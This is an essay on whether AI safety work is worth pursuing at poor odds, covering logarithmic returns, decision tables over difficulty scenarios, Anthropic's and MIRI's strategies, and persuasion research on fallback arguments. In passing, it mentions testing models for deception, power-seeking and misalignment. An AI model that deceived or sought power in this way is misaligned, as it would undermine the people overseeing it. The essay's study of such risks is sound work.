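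The funder wants good evidence about the gain from funding, and a high chance of success is a crude sign of it, because a likely success can still have a poorly measured gain. Suppose funding raises one route's chance of success from 60% to 60.2% and another's from 2% to 2.5%. If someone could test both routes repeatedly, detecting the first rise would take nearly 70 times as many trials as detecting the second.

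A minimum chance of success can also protect people from start-up costs. Suppose the grant is $1 million, and route A first needs $4 million for staff and computers, while route B already has them. With the $4 million included, A gives 0.1 points per million dollars and B gives 0.2. Including such costs in the calculation is better than setting a minimum, but people comparing many projects quickly may prefer a rule that keeps them out of expensive new ventures with poor prospects.

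The argument for requiring a minimum chance of success is strongest for work that gives no feedback. Someone who spends a career on an approach with a 2% chance will probably fail, and someone on a hopeless approach certainly will, so both learn little from decades without success about which kind they chose. When work produces intermediate results, people can notice a mistake and switch to another approach.

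A person who can't work well at long odds should probably choose B and leave A to somebody else. 80,000 Hours warns that people who find a field totally demotivating will have almost no impact in it, and its scores for personal fit allow for a hundredfold difference between people.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work it would take to solve AI safety, perhaps not even to within a factor of a thousand. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the value of work on such problems.

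He assumed that a problem has a fixed difficulty D. People solve it completely once they have spent D, and get nothing before that. They don't know D, even roughly. His test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than about 30% likely to contain the answer. A simple way to represent this is to treat every tenfold range between some lowest plausible difficulty x and some highest plausible difficulty y as equally likely. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

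ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x),

and the chance that one more unit of spending solves the problem, as judged before any work begins, is

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)).

Spending has *logarithmic returns*, which means that each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success but costs twice as much as the one before.

For example, suppose solving a problem could cost anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion, with a 25% chance that the amount needed falls within each of the four factors of ten in that range. Each doubling of spending then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Doubling from $10 million to $20 million costs $10 million, while doubling from $1 billion to $2 billion costs a hundred times as much for the same gain.

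If people have already spent $1 billion and failed, they can rule out the cheaper half of the range, and the next doubling of spending then has a 15% chance of success. Failure has therefore made the next doubling look more promising. This strange result follows from the model's assumptions that the problem has a solution and that spending $100 billion is certain to find it.

A reader pointed out the first assumption, that the problem can be solved, by asking how long Cotton-Barratt expected to practice before a spell from *Harry Potter* worked. He replied that if a problem is solvable with probability p, working on it is worth p times what it would be if the problem were certainly solvable. Suppose p starts at 50%. After people spend $1 billion without success, p falls to 33%, and doubling the total spending has a 5% chance of success. The chance that the problem is impossible therefore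 reduces the value of the work in proportion, as long as people revise p when they fail.

The model has other limits that matter for AI. It treats money spent this year as interchangeable with money spent in 20 years, but the work has to finish before someone builds the dangerous system. It can also fail when part of the difficulty is well known. If every solution requires a long and predictable engineering project, even clever research won't succeed until people have funded that project.

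Cotton-Barratt later argued that whole fields containing many different problems should also show roughly logarithmic returns. As the rule predicts, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown steadily while research spending has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. The rule is least reliable early and late in a field's life, since early work may achieve more than it predicts and late work may achieve less.

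When returns are logarithmic, dividing a field's total chance of success by its number of workers overstates how much a newcomer will add. If returns began at 10 people and the field now has 1,000, the average share per worker is about 4.6 times the next person's contribution, since ln(1,000/10) ≈ 4.6. A commenter on one career calculation made the same objection, saying that 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

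The rule describes how returns change as spending grows, but not how large they are. Cotton-Barratt could estimate their size for medicine from how much longer people were living. If research spending grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. AI safety has no comparable data, because nobody can observe how much the chance of survival has risen.

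### How much tractability can vary

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 used logarithmic returns to argue that most problems people seriously consider lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. It started from a typical problem, which a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving:

1. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling. Reaching even a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources.
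2. With 1,000 times the resources, humanity could probably do much better than that on nearly any problem that has a solution, including very hard ones like starting a colony on Mars.
3. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be almost solved after a single doubling. People rarely find an important, neglected problem that easy.
4. So most problems fall between 1% and 100% per doubling.

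If this is right, pessimism about the odds can lower a problem's priority by a factor of about ten compared with a typical problem, while importance and neglectedness can differ between problems by factors of a million or more. How bad the catastrophe is and how few people are working to prevent it would then matter more than how hard the work is.

But the argument has exceptions, and pessimists about AI think alignment is one of them. A problem may have no solution, or it may have one that nobody knows how to look for. Physicists, for example, wouldn't know what to try to achieve teleportation even if they had more money. In its 2024 update, MIRI described most alignment research as unrelated to the core difficulties or as assuming them away. If doubling such work has only a 0.01% chance of solving the problem, the lowest tractability on 80,000 Hours' scale, then doing 1,000 times as much,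 or about ten doublings, adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success.

Paul Christiano saw the problem quite differently some years before his warnings of 2026. According to *Why AI risk might be solved*, he thought people usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and that early failure is weak evidence that it is hard. If the clean version of alignment proved impossible, he expected the messy version to be a long list of fairly easy tasks. Those tasks would require a large, well-organized effort, and each added worker could do about as much good as the last.

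The hundredfold range can't settle the argument between them because it follows from step 2, which MIRI would deny about current research.

### Four worlds

Wiblin's four possibilities from 2015 are convenient for making decisions without settling the argument. Safety work might be unnecessary, fairly straightforward, a close call or almost impossible. Suppose that doubling technical research adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, but only if the problem is a close call. An optimist who gives that case a 30% chance should expect a gain of 0.3 points. A pessimist who gives it 10% should expect 0.1 points, which is still well above zero.

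Other kinds of work help in other cases. In the next table, doubling a campaign for a treaty to halt AI development adds 0.2 points whether the problem is a close call or almost impossible. All the figures are invented.

| | Optimist's credence | Pessimist's credence | Gain from doubling research | Gain from doubling the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | 40% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly straightforward | 25% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
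| Close call | 30% | 10% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Almost impossible | 5% | 80% | 0 | 0.2 points |
| **Optimist's expected gain** | | | 0.30 points | 0.07 points |
| **Pessimist's expected gain** | | | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

The pessimist has good reason to prefer the campaign, but not to put everything into it. With logarithmic returns, each extra dollar does less good as an option's funding grows. If each doubling of funding gains *a* for research and *b* for the campaign, the best share of the total for research is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where the last dollar does equal good in both. By this formula, the optimist should want 81% of the money to go to research, and the pessimist 36%.

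These shares apply to everyone's combined spending. A single donor might sensibly give only to whichever option others have underfunded, and a single researcher can't split a career in these proportions. In what 80,000 Hours calls the "portfolio approach", a large group spreads out over several problems, and its members go where they are most useful compared with the others.

If research might do harm, pessimism can make its expected value negative. Suppose a program helps companies build powerful systems sooner, which reduces the gain by 0.2 points in the almost impossible case. The optimist's expected gain falls only from 0.30 to 0.29 points, but the pessimist's falls from 0.10 to −0.06, so by the pessimist's odds the program is worth stopping. This may be the most important practical disagreement between them, since a pessimist who only expected less benefit could still welcome the optimist's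 work.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes planning of this kind inside an AI company. It lists three scenarios:

- In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic would turn toward misuse and the effects of AI on jobs and international power.
- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to other developers.
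- In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic would collect evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent its development.

Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario, because it thought safety research could make the biggest difference there. It also worked on telling the scenarios apart. Tests for deception or power-seeking are useful in every scenario, since they can show either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous and should not exist.

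Chris Olah of Anthropic has described the difficulty of AI safety as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands this spectrum into a ten-step scale. On this view, research makes a good outcome more likely by developing methods that work in progressively harder cases. Researchers can see which cases current methods don't cover without knowing how hard the problem actually is.

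The plan requires recognizing the pessimistic scenario in time, which is difficult. Anthropic warned that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until someone had built a very powerful system, and said the company should assume it could be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In a later plan, Anthropic described repeatedly testing a model for signs of misalignment, rewinding its training and trying again. If these attempts kept failing in consistent ways, the company would change its plans and try to explain why alignment did not seem tractable.

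To take that way out, Anthropic would have to declare its own main product unsafe to build. A company that sells AI will find it easier to try once more than to conclude that the next attempt is hopeless. Anthropic also does safety research on some of the most advanced models, which it has to build first, and it acknowledged that building them could speed up dangerous technology. For the pessimist in the table, that risk could outweigh everything the research achieves.

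### MIRI's move to policy

MIRI changed its work as its beliefs about the odds changed. In 2017 it began a new program of engineering-heavy alignment research. By December 2020 its leaders judged that the program had "largely failed". They spent the next two years looking for other plans, and in 2023 they put policy and communication first.

They had lost hope in a technical solution, and they had also seen more public interest in the danger than they expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests, who included MIRI's chief executive, for their p(doom).

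MIRI's stated reason was that its other plans seemed even less likely to succeed. But a plan with a 1% chance of success may be a worse choice than one with a 0.5% chance if MIRI can do more to improve the second plan's odds. The public's new interest is a better reason, because it suggests that each speech or briefing would now have more effect. The staff member who thought MIRI's long-term strength was in research was also considering where MIRI could contribute most, but reached the opposite conclusion.

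In January 2024 MIRI still planned to expand its research team. By the end of 2025, its appeal for funds described two teams working to stop the race to superintelligence, one for communications and one for governance. The governance team had studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI requires, and had drafted a treaty (MIRI, 2025).

### Plans for different amounts of political will

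A treaty campaign and technical research may each depend on how much governments are willing to do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by the political will they need and the time they would provide for safety work. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years of slow, controlled development. In plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support.

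Everyone would rather have ten years than a few months, so working out the best plan is fairly easy, but choosing what to work on is harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that plan D has a 40% chance of being the one available, and that humanity's chance of survival is 40% under plan D and 80% under plan A. Raising the chance of survival under plan D by one percentage point raises the overall chance by 40% × 1 = 0.4 points. Moving one point of probability from plan D to plan A raises it by 1% × (80% − 40%), which is also 0.4 points.

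The choice then depends on which of those changes takes less effort. A campaigner who thinks plan A has almost no chance may still, by making it slightly more likely, do as much good as a researcher who improves the plan that companies will probably use. MIRI's own strategy has a similar fallback. If governments won't agree to halt development now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later.

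### Spending the money elsewhere

Safety work can have some value at poor odds and still be a worse choice than something else. Suppose a donor who counts only people now alive thinks safety work saves a life for every $2,500, compared with $4,000 for bednets. The donor then lowers their estimate of the chance of a close call from 30% to 10%. If safety work helps only in a close call, its cost per life saved triples to $7,500, and the donor should switch to bednets.

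Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports a much larger gap in the other direction. On the scores 80,000 Hours published in 2016, AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. A threefold cut would hardly affect a gap that large. But the gap depends heavily on how much future generations count. 80,000 Hours also now says its scores exaggerate such differences, because any very high score may be a mistake.

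Some people who care about the distant future also recommend work other than preventing catastrophes such as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that decisions in this century could fix values and institutions for a very long time, including how people treat digital minds and who controls resources in space. Improving those decisions might do as much good as improving humanity's chance of survival.

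The paper separates the two kinds of benefit. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids one, with b for doing nothing and x for taking some action. The action's total benefit is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The left-hand part comes from making survival more likely and the right-hand part from making the surviving future better. In one of the paper's examples, a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the authoritarian rule subtracts 5.

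This is a sound objection to caring only about survival, but it is weaker for people who expect catastrophe, because the value of improving the future is multiplied by Pₓ, the chance of survival. An action that makes the future 1% better is worth 0.9 if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and 0.1 if the chance is 10%. Adding half a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth 0.5 in both cases. A pessimist therefore has less reason to work on improving the long-term future, unless the reasons for pessimism also make the chance of survival much harder to improve.

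Pessimism about AI also weakens the case for bednets, though less than it weakens the case for AI safety work. A donor who expects everyone to die in an AI catastrophe in ten years must expect that to include the children they save. Each child still gains ten years, which may be the best use of the donor's money.

Optimism can also give people a reason to leave. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told others this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the remaining 1%. The post grants that "1% of huge is huge", but argues that people should notice when their top priority may have become 100 times less important and feel free to stop.

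If the researcher's work matters only in that 1% of cases, its value has fallen by four points on 80,000 Hours' scale. 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another when their scores differ by that much, so he should at least compare his job with the alternatives again.

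## Does offering a fallback weaken the case?

Anyone who keeps working on AI safety at poor odds has to decide what to tell other people about those odds. The commenter who described the argument from enormous stakes as a fallback in 2015 didn't think it unsound, but still advised against relying on it. The commenter gave no reason, though there are four plausible ones:

- Listeners may take a fallback as a sign that the speaker doubts the main claim.
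- The fallback may be the weaker argument, and may lower people's opinion of the whole case.
- People who hear that the work will probably fail may see no point in joining it.
- Critics may call the whole case a Pascal's mugging and stop listening.

### The New Yorker profile

Critics were already using that label. A few weeks before the commenter wrote, the New Yorker published *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long profile of Bostrom. Much of it is about his life and his reasons for thinking that AI could be dangerous. One paragraph describes his arithmetic about tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

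Khatchadourian's paraphrase made the argument easier to mock. Bostrom had used finite numbers, but Khatchadourian wrote that extinction would be "near-infinitely bad", and that this was so "no matter how improbable extinction may be". Bostrom's calculation concerns a tiny reduction in the risk and works just as well if the risk itself is large, but readers of the paraphrase could easily conclude that the case for safety work assumes a remote danger. Khatchadourian then summed up the argument as Bostrom's belief that "his work could dwarf the moral importance of anything else", which turned a claim about the value of preventing extinction into one about Bostrom's own importance.

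The article also contains arguments that don't depend on tiny chances. David McAllester, who led a panel on the long-term consequences of AI at a meeting of researchers, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that humanity was safe for fifty years. A 1% chance of disaster within fifty years is a good reason for research even if digital minds are left out of the count. But a reader who quoted the article in the discussion of Wiblin's post chose the passage with the arithmetic.

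The participants then argued about whether Bostrom had said it. One reported asking Bostrom, who said he had never put the argument that way to the journalist. Another replied that the argument came straight from one of Bostrom's papers, and that people had heard him make a similar one at a conference. Both accounts could be true, since the journalist could have taken the argument from the paper.

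A defender of the field granted that the argument was in print, but said it was neither the main reason nor the best one for doing the work, and that critics should find and answer the strongest argument before dismissing the field. One critic replied that any group can offer an argument, hear a good objection to it and then point to other arguments that the objection doesn't affect. Another participant said that people kept citing Bostrom to show that the subject was respectable, so its defenders would have to keep explaining that their case was stronger than his.

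The defender was right that an objection to Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't affect Wiblin's 1-in-17,000 estimate. But advocates can't choose which of their arguments the public hears. Someone in the thread suggested that the argument from astronomical stakes keeps coming up because it has the strongest implications, even if it isn't the most robust. Those implications also make it the most quotable. Bostrom published it for academics in 2013, and it appeared in a magazine two years later.

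The label "Pascalian" is fairer to some advocates than to others. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Daniel Speyer calls it a straw man to say that the case for AI safety depends on multiplying a tiny chance of advanced AI by a huge impact, and claims that no major advocate has argued this way. Khatchadourian's paraphrase comes close to attributing such an argument to Bostrom. But Speyer also applies the label to pessimists, arguing that if humanity's chance of survival is so small that people need logarithms to track it, then appealing to how good the future could be is Pascalian too. He doubts that the odds are that low, because a person's best model may leave out a great deal, and their overall estimate should allow for that.

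An advocate who puts the field's chance of success at 3% can therefore reject the label by citing that estimate, but one who says the work would be worthwhile at any odds has already accepted the label.

### Adding a weaker argument

*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which people who put together an offer assumed that more is better, while people who judged it seemed to average its parts. Suppose a listener rates the argument from likely success at 8 out of 10 and the fallback at 4. Adding the ratings gives 12, but averaging them gives 6, which is lower than the 8 for the first argument alone.

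In their first study, Weaver and colleagues recruited 54 people online. Twelve imagined they were selling an iPod with a cover and wanted buyers to think it valuable. They could add one free song, and 11 of the 12 did. The other 42 each saw one version of the package and said what they would pay. On average, they would pay $242 without the song and $177 with it. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about $5 to $125.

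People may treat reasons differently from products, because a bad reason to quit smoking doesn't make the good ones less true. In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) tested this with real public-information campaigns, comparing the full list of ten reasons with a short list of only the strongest. Readers answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

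| Message | Readers | Short list | Ten reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking (2 reasons or 10) | 34 smokers | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Vote (3 or 10) | 107 students | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Apply to the University of Michigan (1 or 10) | 223 people online | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The short list did better each time. When the researchers asked other people to design the smoking campaign, 88% chose the long list. Another study, about exercise, included 54 students who wanted to be fit. Those who enjoy thinking hard preferred the short list (5.0 against 3.7), while the others slightly preferred the long one. This is a problem for advocates of AI safety, who mostly address people who think hard.

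But the effect shrinks as the samples grow, and the main results only just reach statistical significance. Both patterns are common when small studies exaggerate an effect. Some of the disagreement between designers and readers may also come from what each group saw. The designers saw both lists while the readers saw one, and buyers tend to like a bundle more when they can compare it directly with its main item.

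The experiments also differ from the situation the 2015 commenter had in mind, in which a speaker offers the fallback only after the listener has rejected the main argument. Readers in the experiments saw every reason at once. If listeners average the arguments they hear, adding a fallback after a rejection should help. For a listener who rates the argument from likely success 1 out of 10 and the fallback 4, the average rises from 1 to 2.5. Weaver and colleagues suggest that putting arguments on separate pages, or leaving time between them, might also lead people to add their ratings instead of averaging them.

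A fallback can do more damage if listeners think it is a bad argument and not just a weaker one. In an older experiment that Weaver and colleagues describe, students read either three strong arguments for a new university exam or nine specious ones. Students who might have to take the exam found the three strong arguments more persuasive, while students whom it wouldn't affect went by the number of arguments. A specious argument may also make listeners distrust the speaker and doubt everything else they say. Someone who thinks multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes is a fallacy may start to doubt the speaker's account of technical progress too.

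### How much the wording matters

A much larger body of evidence suggests that none of these effects will be large. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 people. Each study compared two versions of a message, such as a story against statistics. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured the difference in persuasiveness by a correlation, r, which is 0 when the versions do equally well. If half the audience agrees overall, an r of 0.10 means that one version persuades roughly 55 people in a hundred and the other 45.

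The typical r was 0.10. The next table shows the choices most relevant to a fallback. Its last column gives the range where a new study's result would probably fall.

| Change to the message | Studies | Average r | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions opposing arguments | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Makes a stronger appeal to fear | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Makes the threat look more severe | 55 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
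| Uses stronger arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Makes the recommended action look more effective | 24 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Makes people look more able to take the action | 21 | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.50 |
| Tells people that even a small contribution helps | 34 | 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Gives more evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Nearly all the ranges include zero, so a change that helps on average can still backfire with a particular audience. Only two of the 30 choices were reliably better one way than the other, and one of those was giving more evidence. This limits the lesson of the top-ten lists. Adding a weaker reason may hurt, but adding evidence for the same claim usually helps, so an advocate who expects success should spend any extra time showing why they expect it.

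O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that two versions of a message can both work very well and so hardly differ in effect. A small difference between versions therefore doesn't mean that the messages fail to persuade.

### Admitting doubt

The first row of the table gives the best evidence on whether admitting a weakness makes a speaker less persuasive. Across 107 studies with about 20,000 participants, messages that mentioned opposing arguments were almost exactly as persuasive as those that didn't.

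That average combines two kinds of message that O'Keefe had earlier found to have different effects. Outside advertising, a message that raises an objection and answers it is more persuasive than a one-sided message, and people find it more credible. A message that raises an objection without answering it is less persuasive than a one-sided message, and people find it no more credible.

A fallback can easily become the less persuasive kind of message. A speaker who says "we can probably solve this, but even if we can't, the stakes justify trying" brings up the possibility of failure and argues that it shouldn't change the decision, but gives no reason to think failure is unlikely. Listeners who care about the odds may hear only a concession. It would be better to explain why success is more likely than critics suppose before turning to the stakes.

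Some evidence suggests that admitting a weakness can help even without an answer to it. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) found that a small amount of negative information in a product description could make people like the product more. The effect depended on the order of the information. It also appeared when people processed the description with little effort, so it is a poor guide to how someone will weigh a career or a treaty.

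Bostrom made a similar admission in *Superintelligence*, writing that many of the book's points were probably wrong and that he didn't know which ones. The book still became a bestseller, and Bill Gates recommended it. This doesn't show whether the admission helped, but it can't have done much harm.

### Whether the work seems likely to succeed

Perceived efficacy is a person's belief that an action would work and that they can take it. The figures from O'Keefe and Hoeken suggest that efficacy matters more to persuasion than severity does. Making the recommended action look more effective had an average r of 0.20, against 0.12 for making the threat look worse. Someone who switches from arguing that success is likely to arguing the fallback replaces a claim about efficacy with one about severity, which seems likely to make the case less persuasive.

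The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different studies and their likely ranges overlap heavily. O'Keefe and Hoeken also left out a well-known 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues. That meta-analysis combined studies comparing a frightening message with a milder one and studies comparing a frightening message with no message, so its averages couldn't show the effect of changing the wording.

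Efficacy also means something different in AI safety. A smoker who quits can expect to lower their own risk, but hardly anyone expects to prevent an AI catastrophe personally. The result about small contributions may be more relevant. Messages of this kind, which typically tell donors that even a penny will help, were among the most effective changes O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed. That is encouraging for people who defend safety work by its marginal contribution, because they can admit that one person's share is tiny and still say that it counts. But a penny costs the donor almost nothing, and the same words may not persuade someone to give up a career.

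One commenter thought Yudkowsky's appeal to log odds would fail with newcomers. People who don't already count future generations may not be moved by raising humanity's chances from 0.1% to 0.2%, at great personal cost, in what they believe are their last ten years. By Gowers's reasoning, anyone who could produce that increase alone would have an excellent reason to try, so newcomers more likely doubt that their own work would achieve it. The commenter had just conceded to a defender of Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky considered alignment very difficult but not impossible, yet still wanted newcomers to hear that the odds may be better than Yudkowsky thinks.

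### How readers took the 2022 post

In his post about dying with dignity, Yudkowsky went further than offering a fallback and told readers to expect failure. Their reactions in the comments varied widely.

Some readers decided to act. One had assumed that experts would take care of the problem. They wrote that the post, together with a report on alignment strategies, had shown them that "we actually have no idea what to do", and that this finally convinced them to work on it. Another had "very much" the same experience and decided to reorganize their life. A third concluded that if alignment was going to fail, people should try to stop anyone from building the dangerous systems, and argued for a campaign in Washington.

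Others lost heart. One said that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it. Another planned to go out drinking. A reader who had cried over the post asked for advice on mental health, partly because distress might make researchers less productive. Another said they would work harder if they had a promising idea, but had none, so they would just tend their garden.

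Several people thought the framing was the problem. One suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the estimate just as bleak. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought people should try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, since some people are more likely to lose touch with reality and others to lose motivation.

These comments can't show which reaction was more common. The commenters already followed Yudkowsky's work, and anyone who gave up on the subject had little reason to comment. They also described what they intended to do, and nobody checked who was still working on alignment a year later. Votes for the post are no better as evidence. One reader voted for it because there was no button for giving Yudkowsky a hug, and another, who put the chance of success at about 30%, did so because they wanted people to share their beliefs openly.

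Still, the readers who acted seem to have learned from the low estimate that nobody else had the problem under control. Bad odds can make people less confident that the work will succeed but more convinced that their help is needed. A message that gives the odds and then names a job nobody is doing might still convince people that they are needed, while discouraging them less.

### When a fallback helps

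Advocates offer a fallback mainly to people who think the work is hopeless, so its effect depends on how many of them are in the audience. Suppose 80% of an audience is open to the idea that safety work will probably succeed and 20% thinks it hopeless. The optimistic argument alone persuades 60% of the first group and 5% of the second. In this example, adding the fallback loses a little support in the first group and gains a lot in the second.

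| | Open to likely success (80%) | Think it hopeless (20%) | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic argument only | 60% | 5% | 49% |
| Fallback added for everyone | 55% | 30% | 50% |
| Fallback added only for those who think it hopeless | 60% | 30% | 54% |

Offering the fallback to everyone makes almost no difference, while offering it only to people who reject the main argument gains five points. A speaker can easily do the latter in conversation by waiting for the objection. An article or speech gives the whole audience both arguments, and as the New Yorker profile showed, a stranger may repeat whichever part is most striking.

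A fallback also protects the case against bad news. Suppose the optimistic argument recruits 55 people out of a hundred and the version with a fallback recruits 45, which is a typical difference between two messages. Later, new evidence may make success look unlikely. If it does, 70% of the first group quit, because they joined on the understanding that the work would probably succeed, but only 20% of the second group do. That leaves about 17 people from the first group and 36 from the second. If q is the chance of such bad news, the version with the fallback retains more people on average when

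45 − 9q > 55 − 38.5q,

which is true when q is above about 34%.

The quitting rates are guesses, but disappointments of this kind happen. In 2020, MIRI judged that the research program it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. People who had joined only because they expected that program to succeed would have had no reason to help with MIRI's next plan. A field that trains researchers for years can't ignore this problem, even though a campaign that only needs support for a single vote next month could.

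### An experiment that would test a fallback

The experiments on iPods and top-ten lists can only suggest how people would react to a fallback about AI. A direct test would begin by asking participants how likely they think it is that safety work will succeed. Everyone would then read the same account of the danger, followed by one of four endings chosen at random:

1. The work will probably succeed.
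2. The work will probably succeed, and the stakes would justify it even if success were unlikely.
3. The work will probably fail, but the stakes justify it.
4. Nobody knows the odds, but more work would improve them.

Comparing the first two endings would show the effect of adding a fallback, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of removing the optimistic claim. The fourth is the argument that any gain in the odds is worth pursuing. Another version could present the fallback only after participants had read a skeptic's objection, to test whether it weakens the case less as a reply.

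The researchers should measure the four possible harms separately. They could ask participants whether the writer seems to believe the main claim, how strong the argument is, whether their own help would matter, and whether the reasoning would oblige them to pay a mugger. They should also give participants money they can keep or donate, because people can agree with an article without giving anything up. A month later, they could send everyone a discouraging news report and offer the chance to donate again, to test whether the fallback keeps people from quitting.

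Such a study would need roughly 400 people in each group, or 1,600 for four endings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (an r of about 0.10). The largest comparison of short and long lists had about 110 people in each group, which gave it only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference that small. Comparing hopeful and hopeless participants within each group would require many more people.

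### What an advocate may honestly say

An advocate who thinks success is likely can honestly follow the commenter's 2015 advice. But many people in the field think success is unlikely, and they could follow the advice only by saying something they doubt.

Choosing which of two sound arguments to give first is not dishonest. Someone who accepts both may lead with likely success and mention the fallback only if a listener asks what happens if the work fails, as long as the listener ends up with a fair idea of the odds. But saying "we can solve this" while privately putting the chance at 3% is misleading. Although it is true that success is possible, most people will take the sentence to mean that success is likely.

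How much the odds matter to listeners depends on what the advocate is asking them to do. Someone deciding whether to support a law that makes AI companies report accidents might reasonably say yes whether safety work has a 3% or a 60% chance of success, because the law would burden them little. A student deciding whether to give up medicine for alignment research might choose differently at 3% than at 60%. The advocate should tell that student their real estimate and the reasons for it before the student decides, even if the student doesn't ask.

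An advocate can also make a hopeful claim that depends on a condition. Someone at MIRI might think that an international halt would probably prevent catastrophe, while doubting that governments will agree to one. That person can honestly say the first part in public if they also say how unlikely a halt seems. Similarly, an advocate who puts the chance of success at 5% but respects colleagues who put it at 30% can report both numbers, but giving only the 30% would use the colleagues' estimate to hide their own.

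Overstating the odds can also mislead other people in the field. If advocates who privately put the chance of success at 5% keep calling it "likely", funders and newcomers, who have few other estimates to go by, will take this as evidence that the work is going well. They may then spend their money or careers on the wrong plan. Pessimists who exaggerate the danger to get attention also mislead people, by making the odds look worse than they are.

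Some advocates may fear that candor will lose them support. Evidence on a related question suggests that candor helps a little. According to *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), messages that openly stated the advocate's conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left it out, with an average r of about 0.10 across 17 studies. This is only mildly reassuring, because stating a conclusion is less risky than stating poor odds.

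Persuasiveness is a poor test of what to say. The largest and most consistent effect O'Keefe and Hoeken found, with an average r of 0.29, came from a sales technique in which the seller says something briefly confusing and then gives a reason to buy. The technique might well get more signatures on a petition about AI, but it would be a bad way to recruit researchers, who will need to know their chances of success to choose what to work on.
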